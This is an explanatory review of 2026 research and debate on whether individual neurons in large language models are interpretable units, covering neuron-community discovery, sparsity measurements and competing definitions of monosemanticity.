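Arora and colleagues had to choose each behaviour before they could look for its neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for groups of neurons and then worked out what each group does. They used ten million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts, plus about 500,000 aimed at behaviours already known to involve few neurons. Llama 3.1 8B predicts the next token after each prompt.

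First, they scored every neuron at the last token of each prompt:

score = |activation × slope of log p|

Here p is the probability of the model's preferred next token. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a slope of 0.2 scores 0.6, a linear estimate of how much log p would change if the neuron were set to zero. The researchers kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

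To check this step, they compared its results with neurons that Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) had found by a different method in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. These were 28 neurons in layer 18 that Llama uses for addition, both in sums and in questions such as "what month is six months after August?", where it first computes 14 and then converts it to February. Feucht and colleagues found them by locating the directions in the residual stream that carry the answer and selecting the neurons that write to those directions. Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while keeping only those 28 in the layer left it at 86 per cent.

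Shilov and colleagues ranked the 14,336 neurons of layer 18 by their average score on the same kinds of prompt. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons for addition, 20 of 26 for hours, 13 of 16 for months and 14 of 15 for weekdays. Forty neurons chosen at random would usually include none of these. Ranking by score can therefore identify neurons that matter, although it misses some, especially for addition. The two methods are independent, but three researchers worked on both studies.

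Next, they built a graph in which each neuron is a point and a link joins two neurons that often appear in the top five on the same prompts. Two neurons that often appear in the top five will share many prompts by chance, so the strength of their link depends on how far the count exceeds the number expected by chance. If two neurons each appear on 100,000 of ten million prompts, they would be expected to share about 1,000, with a standard deviation of roughly 32. A count of 1,400 would be more than 12 standard deviations above that. They kept links whose counts were at least 8 standard deviations above the expected number.

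Shilov and colleagues then used Leiden, a standard algorithm, to divide the graph into communities, which are groups of neurons with strong links to one another. Leiden adds up the links inside each group and subtracts a fixed amount, the resolution, for every pair of members. If two neurons have a link of 50, grouping them adds 18 to the total at a resolution of 32, so they stay together, but lowers it by 14 at a resolution of 64, so they separate. No single resolution suits every behaviour, so the researchers combined the results from six. They also set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which were among the top five on more than a fifth of all prompts, and discarded communities of more than 128 neurons.

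### Three tests for a community

Neurons that often appear together might still be unrelated, so Shilov and colleagues tested every community by intervening on the model with new prompts. They measured the change in its predictions as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same. For example, if a model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, changing them to 0.8 and 0.2 gives a divergence of 0.04, and changing them to 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.79.

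For a given prompt and set of layers, a community had to pass three tests:

- **Necessity.** Setting the community's neurons to zero must change the prediction by at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency.** Setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, must change the prediction by at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity.** Setting the community to zero as well must change the prediction by at least 0.7.

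Without the third test, a community could seem sufficient simply because the prediction didn't depend on those layers.

### Six neurons that follow "an"

The word after "an" should begin with a vowel sound. One community of neurons passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7 per cent of which ended in "an". Shilov and colleagues studied six of its neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. They used 8,000 other prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them, to avoid testing the neurons only where they were known to work. The intact model gave its preferred next word an average probability of 0.57.

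| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the probability of the preferred word |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Remove all neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on ones | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Without the six neurons, the model completed "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". Removing six random neurons had almost no effect. With only 10 of the 86,016 neurons in these layers, the six and the four that are always on, the model made nearly the same predictions. The model did not need the six neurons in some cases, including set phrases such as "to give you an example", where the other words already determine the next one.

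The researchers then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed. In each test, they kept the four always-on neurons and set all the others in the six layers to zero.

| Members of the community kept | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
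| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the effect on its own, yet removing it from the full set makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". A simplified model shows how it can happen. Suppose the probability of a word that begins with a vowel is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x starts at −3 because most words begin with a consonant. The six neurons add 5, 3, 2.5, 1, 1 and 1, bringing x to 10.5.

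| Neurons removed | Total | Probability of a vowel |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 0.99997 |
| The strongest | 5.5 | 0.996 |
| The two strongest | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| The three strongest | 0 | 0.50 |
| All six | −3 | 0.05 |

The full set pushes the total far beyond what the model needs, so removing any one neuron leaves a large margin, and damage appears only when several are missing. The real neurons also influence each other, since those in earlier layers affect the input to later ones, but the results follow the same pattern. A search that removed one unit at a time, like the one that found the LSTM's number units, would have missed all six of these neurons.

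A community that copies names from earlier in a text is less redundant. Removing just one of its neurons, in layer 23, raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The addition neurons of Feucht and colleagues are organised differently, with separate roles. Some distinguish odd sums from even ones, and others track the sum in cycles of 5, 10 or more. Removing just the two odd-even neurons shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours, such as the month before or after.

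### What 10.3 per cent coverage means

The method found thousands of communities. A community of nine neurons controls whether "is" or "are" follows "there", another of eight performs addition, and a third of two suppresses the probability of the word "fraction". A language model sorted the communities into types. Common phrases such as "each other" made up 42.3 per cent of them. Grammar communities made up only 2.9 per cent but accounted for 15.3 per cent of the prompts that any of the sorted communities explained. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

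At least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of nearly nine million held-out prompts. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when a single community had to pass in at least four layers together, and to 3.3 per cent when it had to pass in at least twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons were enough for 6.7 per cent of prompts.

Some groups would pass by luck, because there are many communities and many combinations of layers to try for each prompt. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and layers the same. In a smaller experiment based on one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered about 3 per cent and the real ones 9.9 per cent. The shuffled groups still consist of influential neurons, so this is a demanding baseline. The difference suggests that roughly seven of the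 ten percentage points depend on having the right neurons together. Communities of neurons chosen by activation alone, without slopes, did slightly worse than the shuffled ones, so strong activation is a poor guide to which neurons work together.

The 10.3 per cent is a share of prompts, not of the model's computation. For a covered prompt, a community may explain only what one layer contributes at the last token, leaving the other layers, the attention components and all the earlier tokens unexplained. In "2 + 5 =", for example, the method can find neurons that add the numbers at the equals sign but not those that process the 2 and the 5.

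The other 89.7 per cent of prompts may also involve small groups of neurons that the method missed. It may miss a group because the behaviour is rare in the data, because the scores overlook some of its members, or because the algorithm splits it up. At each resolution, Leiden puts every neuron in exactly one community, so a neuron that takes part in two behaviours can be separated from one set of partners. Some computations may also need more than 128 neurons, or have no sparse form in terms of neurons, and the coverage figure does not separate these cases from failures of the search.

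## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons are interpretable units

By the middle of 2026, researchers had found small groups of neurons that control verb agreement, addition and the word after "an", but they could infer little from these results about the typical neuron in a large model. In October 2026, Cammarata claimed in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are legible, even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers can study them directly instead of first training a sparse autoencoder to untangle them. As in the work on circuits, a neuron here is a hidden unit of an MLP layer.

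Nick Cammarata had earlier helped to build the case against treating neurons as interpretable units. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found the image-model circuit that was used to introduce the idea of superposition. Cammarata also started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL. By that project's most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable.

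Cammarata now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in models being understandable. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which it describes as Anthropic-backed, for more than $5 billion. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, also in The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during the talks. Goodfire's commercial interest makes recounts by outsiders more valuable, though it doesn't make the company's measurements wrong.

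### Recursive generalization as a rival to superposition

Cammarata presents superposition as a second principle of learning. A network normally groups related things in one neuron. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network that runs out of neurons also combines unrelated things because they don't interfere with each other. Many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so a researcher learns very little from knowing which things share a neuron.

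Cammarata argues that the ordinary principle is enough. In a process the essay calls recursive generalization, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and during training comes to detect things close to it, then things close to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step is easy to follow, because "diy" contains the letters and "do it yourself" means the same as "diy", but someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic.

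Both accounts allow a trained neuron to respond to things that look unrelated, so a better test is to watch what happens during training. If Cammarata's theory of recursive generalization is right, each new trigger a neuron acquires should be close to something it already detects. Under superposition, a neuron can acquire a trigger unrelated to its existing ones, provided they rarely occur together. Cammarata has watched neurons grow over training and reports that recursive generalization "holds up everywhere I've seen".

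It is hard to decide what counts as close, because people can connect almost any two things after the fact. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that responds to both web requests and Korean text, and a determined reader could link even these through Korean websites. A stricter test would mix the real steps with steps from other neurons and ask people to rate how natural each one is, without telling them which are real.

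Much of the essay's evidence against superposition comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions represented broader categories instead of combining unrelated things. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had several for particular kinds of car.

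This directly challenges superposition, which predicts that a shortage of neurons will force unrelated features to share neurons. But a language model has to store far more separate facts than an image classifier, so it may run short of neurons even though InceptionV1 does not.

Cammarata also reinterprets two standard examples from the same model. One is a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The other is the 2019 circuit, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons would have to recover it from that combination, and Cammarata reports that none does. This is the stronger argument because it concerns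 how the network uses the neurons, whereas the V shape is a new label for the same activations.

### What the 90 per cent figure counts

Cammarata's main figure for language models counts poles instead of neurons. In a gated MLP layer, a neuron's activation is

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

where "gate" and "up" are two linear projections of the layer's input. SiLU leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and brings a large negative one close to zero. The table shows the four combinations of sign.

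| Gate | Up | SiLU(gate) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.28 |

When the gate is open, as in the top two rows, the neuron can be strongly active in either of two directions, called poles.

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. The breakdown has no category for poles with two clear but unrelated jobs.

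Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons. A neuron whose positive pole responds to dates and whose negative pole responds to recipes counts as two clean poles, although most earlier researchers would have called the neuron polysemantic. If the two poles of a neuron were clean independently of each other, 90 per cent clean poles would mean that 81 per cent of neurons had two clean poles (0.9 × 0.9). Counting the poles separately is reasonable because they push the residual stream in opposite directions, but the result is not directly comparable with older percentages.

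In a note, Cammarata explains that the figure also depends on how weak the activations are that the auditor examines. One neuron in the essay responds strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Suppose a neuron like this has a maximum activation of 10 and is active on 1,000 tokens in a sample.

| Activation | Number of tokens | Subject of the text |
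|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 20 | The *Titanic* |
| 2 to 5 | 80 | Other sea voyages |
| Below 2 | 900 | Mixed |

An auditor who keeps only activations above half the maximum sees 20 tokens that suggest one very specific function. An auditor who keeps the top tenth of activations sees 100 tokens, most of them about other voyages, and might record either one broad function or two related ones. Across the full range of activations, the neuron looks hard to interpret. Cammarata opposes a standard cut-off for every neuron and prefers to rely on each neuron's own range. That may suit the neurons better, but it leaves more to the auditor's judgment.

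The results also depend on the tools. Some of the *Titanic* neuron's apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the auditing tool missed because it used only the preceding text. What counts as one job is also partly a choice, for example when a neuron responds to closely related idioms in two languages. Cammarata calls the score a broad pointer and included it because early reviewers wanted a rough number. Cammarata also examined strong activations in smaller sets more closely and found that about 97 per cent of the poles were not arbitrary mixtures.

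The essay contrasts these figures with the median score of 0 that Bricken and colleagues reported for neurons. That score came from a one-block model and covered both weak and strong activations, so part of the improvement may come from larger models and better tools, and part from giving weak activations less weight.

### Removing the weak activations

An auditor can safely ignore weak activations only if the model's output doesn't depend much on them. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested this on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They also work at Goodfire.

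Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer contains many small MLPs, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and a shared expert processes every token. In each layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, set the other 92.2 per cent to zero, and left the shared expert unchanged. This raised the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, by 2.9 per cent.

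If the loss started at 2.00, it would rise to 2.058, and the model's typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean) would fall from 13.5 to 12.8 per cent. This average change is small, and the test is demanding, because removing all the weak activations together would reveal cases where some compensate when others are removed. There can still be large errors on a few tokens when the average change is small.

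The result supports the conclusion that a neuron has most of its influence when it is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues place the influential range above the 97th percentile of a neuron's activations and below the 3rd. The result does not show that the model could do without 92.2 per cent of its neurons, because the selection changes with every token, and a neuron that is weak on one word may be among the strongest on the next.

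### Modes defined by circuits

A neuron can be strongly active in several kinds of text without doing several different things. Tigges and colleagues therefore grouped its activations by what they do in the network:

1. For a given strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output. Together these form a subcircuit.
2. They worked out the function of each subcircuit.
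3. They clustered similar subcircuits into what they call modes.

Suppose a neuron activates on "Denver" in a sports report and on "Rockies" in a hiking guide. If the same later neurons use its output both times to identify the state of Colorado, the neuron has one mode. If it also activates on storm warnings, and different neurons use its output there, it has two. In NeuronScope, Liu and colleagues start from descriptions of the texts that activate a neuron, so their method might separate the sports report from the hiking guide.

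Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that is overwhelmingly more important than the rest. The remaining neurons have a few modes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and their appendix describes a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode.

These counts still depend on the analyst's choices. A stricter clustering threshold would produce more modes, and weighting modes by their effect makes a rare one look negligible. That weighting is right for predicting the model's average behaviour, but the rare mode could be the important one for someone trying to find out why a model occasionally does something dangerous.

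### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and describe them in ordinary language. They then gave the descriptions to another model and tested what it could do with them.

In the detection test, the model predicted whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. But random text is an easy baseline because it seldom contains near misses. For example, the description "days of the week", which Huang and colleagues found inaccurate for one neuron, would still score well against random text, which rarely mentions days.

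A judge that is highly accurate in a test like this can also raise many false alarms in ordinary use. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95 per cent of both active and inactive passages. Among 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones, but it would also flag 4,995 of the 99,900 inactive ones.

The simulation test is more demanding. The model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, in text where the neuron was strongly active. Tigges and colleagues removed the real neuron and measured how much of the resulting increase in loss the simulated activations reversed. On average, the simulations reversed 73 per cent of the recoverable increase. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.12 and at most 0.10 of that was recoverable, a simulation at the average would recover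 0.073, or about 61 per cent of the total increase.

This score weights each mistake by its effect on the model, unlike the correlation scores of Bills and colleagues. It covers only the strong activations, so it does not test whether a description explains the weaker ones.

In a third test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, some of which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore capture something that activates the neurons and don't just list passages from the corpus. The test would not show whether a neuron also has a second meaning that its description omits.

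### What a neuron adds to the output

All the tests so far start with the text that activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published on 23 November, instead examined neurons' effects on the model's output. Shone and Dunlap tested neurons differently from Goodfire, but they did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire.

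A neuron adds a fixed output vector, w, to the residual stream in proportion to its activation, a. The input side of the neuron determines a, and many different contexts can produce the same value. The output is much more limited, because the neuron can change only how much of w it adds and with which sign. Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They also addressed three common objections to studying neurons.

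**A neuron responds to unrelated inputs.** Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" in both. Its strong activations are all negative, so it adds "John" through −w. The automatic description from Choi and colleagues covers when the neuron is active but does not mention "John".

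This neuron has one clear effect on the output, but a person who sorted its inputs by topic would find computer security and the Bible, and would probably call it polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap also checked how often a neuron's output adds two unrelated concepts at once, as it would if w contained both "John" and "purple". They found this in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

That is evidence against one consequence of superposition, that a neuron's output vector should often combine unrelated features. The evidence depends on the J-lens detecting both concepts when they are present. It also leaves open whether "John" is a single concept. The program and the evangelist share only a name, so the neuron may follow a word's form rather than its meaning, as Ait Hou and Hwa found for many neurons on the input side. This would be unsurprising at layer 28 of 32, where the model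 is close to predicting the next token.

Although representations change between layers, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A researcher tracing a circuit can therefore describe a signal in the same terms throughout the network. If each layer used its own coordinates, a description of a neuron's output in layer 10 would be useless for interpreting one in layer 20.

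Shone and Dunlap largely confirm the objection that facts are spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* had reported that suppressing a single neuron could make a model lose facts about one person or other entity. The two findings are compatible if such neurons are exceptional, or if they help the model to recognise an entity before many other neurons supply the details.

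Which side matters more depends on the purpose. To explain why the model wrote "John", a researcher needs the output side. A researcher who wants to use the neuron to detect discussions of password cracking needs the input side, and the Gospel question would be a false positive.

In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons using both sides and compared them with other tools. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained steering methods did. These are good results for neurons that need no extra training or labels. The trained classifiers may do better because they combine information from many neurons, because they learn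 from labelled examples, or both.

### More neurons per token in larger models

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use every MLP neuron for every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent.

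In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
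| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models are sparser in relative terms because the share of neurons falls, but since the number rises, a complete account of one prediction would involve more neurons, even if every one of them had a perfect description. Arora and colleagues needed only on the order of 100 neurons for verb agreement because they were explaining the model's preference between two verb forms, whereas the neurons counted here preserve nearly all of the model's predictions.

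Part of the increase may arise because the study sets its limit as a percentage of each model's loss. A rise of 2.9 per cent is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3, but 0.058 for one with a loss of 2. Larger models usually have lower losses, so the limit allows a smaller absolute rise for them.

The study also counted the neurons again in the model that Goodfire tested. Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons when the shared expert is included, compared with 7.8 per cent when it is not. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12 per cent. The model is still sparse by this count, though less so than by the original one.

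Another criticism is that much of the apparent selectivity of neurons in experts comes from the router, which sorts tokens before an expert receives them. These neurons look unusually selective, meaning that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The criticism may not apply to Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token is being routed, and inneratom-ai did not run the check there. It does not affect Cammarata's 90 per cent figure, because Qwen3-32B is a dense model without a router.

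The title, "LLMs are not already clean", claims more than the results support. The study measures how sparse the models are, but only a study of labels can test how many functions each neuron has. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token even if each had only one function, or just 1,000 if each had five.

### Familiar and unfamiliar text

Bolukbasi and colleagues had already shown that a neuron's apparent meaning can change with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's two publications but asked which prompts and documents they relied on.

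The argument starts from developers' hope that interpretability will help them explain and predict problematic behaviour, including in situations that did not occur in training. A description that works on ordinary text may be of little use in those situations. As a simple test, testingthewaters asks whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt.

The post suggests trying text with a new, random pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests nonsense, tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. In such text, a neuron might take on a role that it rarely has elsewhere, or a normally weak activation might matter.

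Goodfire's synthetic texts go somewhat beyond ordinary corpora, since they activated neurons more strongly than any passage in 10 billion tokens of text. But they were written to target the meaning already in the description, and a neuron's unknown second meaning is more likely to appear in text chosen for another reason. The objection therefore identifies missing evidence but doesn't show that the descriptions fail. The proposed experiments would be fairly easy to run.

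### From legible neurons to complex behaviour

Several established researchers accept that the neurons may be interesting but doubt that they change much. In *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, a news report on Cammarata's essay, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch and argues that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models, and objects that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

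Hilton's figure is hard to check because there is no accepted unit for measuring understanding. The addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found illustrate the concern behind it. These neurons have short descriptions, such as separating odd sums from even ones, but none of the descriptions explains how the model gets from "six months after August" to "February". To explain that, a researcher has to know how the neurons combine and how the attention components bring the right words together.

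Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and has said that some readers took the claims too far. Tigges and colleagues trace subcircuits as well as labeling single neurons, and Shone and Dunlap found readable neurons behind facts. Neither result shows that people could follow the hundreds of thousands of neurons that a large model needs for one token. Readable neurons would make that task easier to begin, since researchers could skip training an autoencoder, but they would still have to build the explanation.

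### Disagreements about data and about the word

Some of the dispute would continue even if both sides had every activation and every ablation result. Two researchers could agree on the whole history of the "iy" neuron and still disagree about whether to call it polysemantic. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* identifies five criteria researchers use to say that a unit has a single meaning, and argues that the same unit can meet one and fail another. The "John" neuron is an example.

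| Criterion | Result for the "John" neuron |
|---|---|
| It fires on a coherent set of inputs | Fails by topic, but may pass by the word that comes next |
| It reliably detects one concept | Unknown, since two prompts do not show how often it misses "John" |
| It has a short description | Passes: "adds 'John'" |
| It plays one causal role | Passes if the role is to make "John" more likely |
| Splitting it further does not help | Depends on whether the two Johns need separate explanations |

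According to *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, only the last two criteria define a single meaning. The unit must correspond to one variable that affects the model's computation, and dividing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The number of meanings therefore depends on which level is chosen. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a unit that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. The definition from Barez and colleagues requires a causal effect on behaviour for two distinct concepts, but it has the same gap because it does not specify when two concepts are distinct.

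Much of the difference between "90 per cent of poles" and earlier scores may come from choices about what counts as one thing, such as counting each pole separately and accepting related offshoots. Cammarata thinks little depends on these choices and cares more about why things share a neuron. That question is empirical, because recursive generalization and superposition make different predictions about training, however "polysemantic" is defined.

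The other open questions about data are whether descriptions hold up on unusual text, how much weak activations matter there, and how far combinations of neurons have effects that their separate descriptions miss. New definitions cannot settle these questions or change the number of neurons a model needs per token. In late November, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent claim. For the test to be fair, inneratom-ai would have to set the activation cut-off, decide how to treat poles and define "one job" before anyone looks at the neurons.
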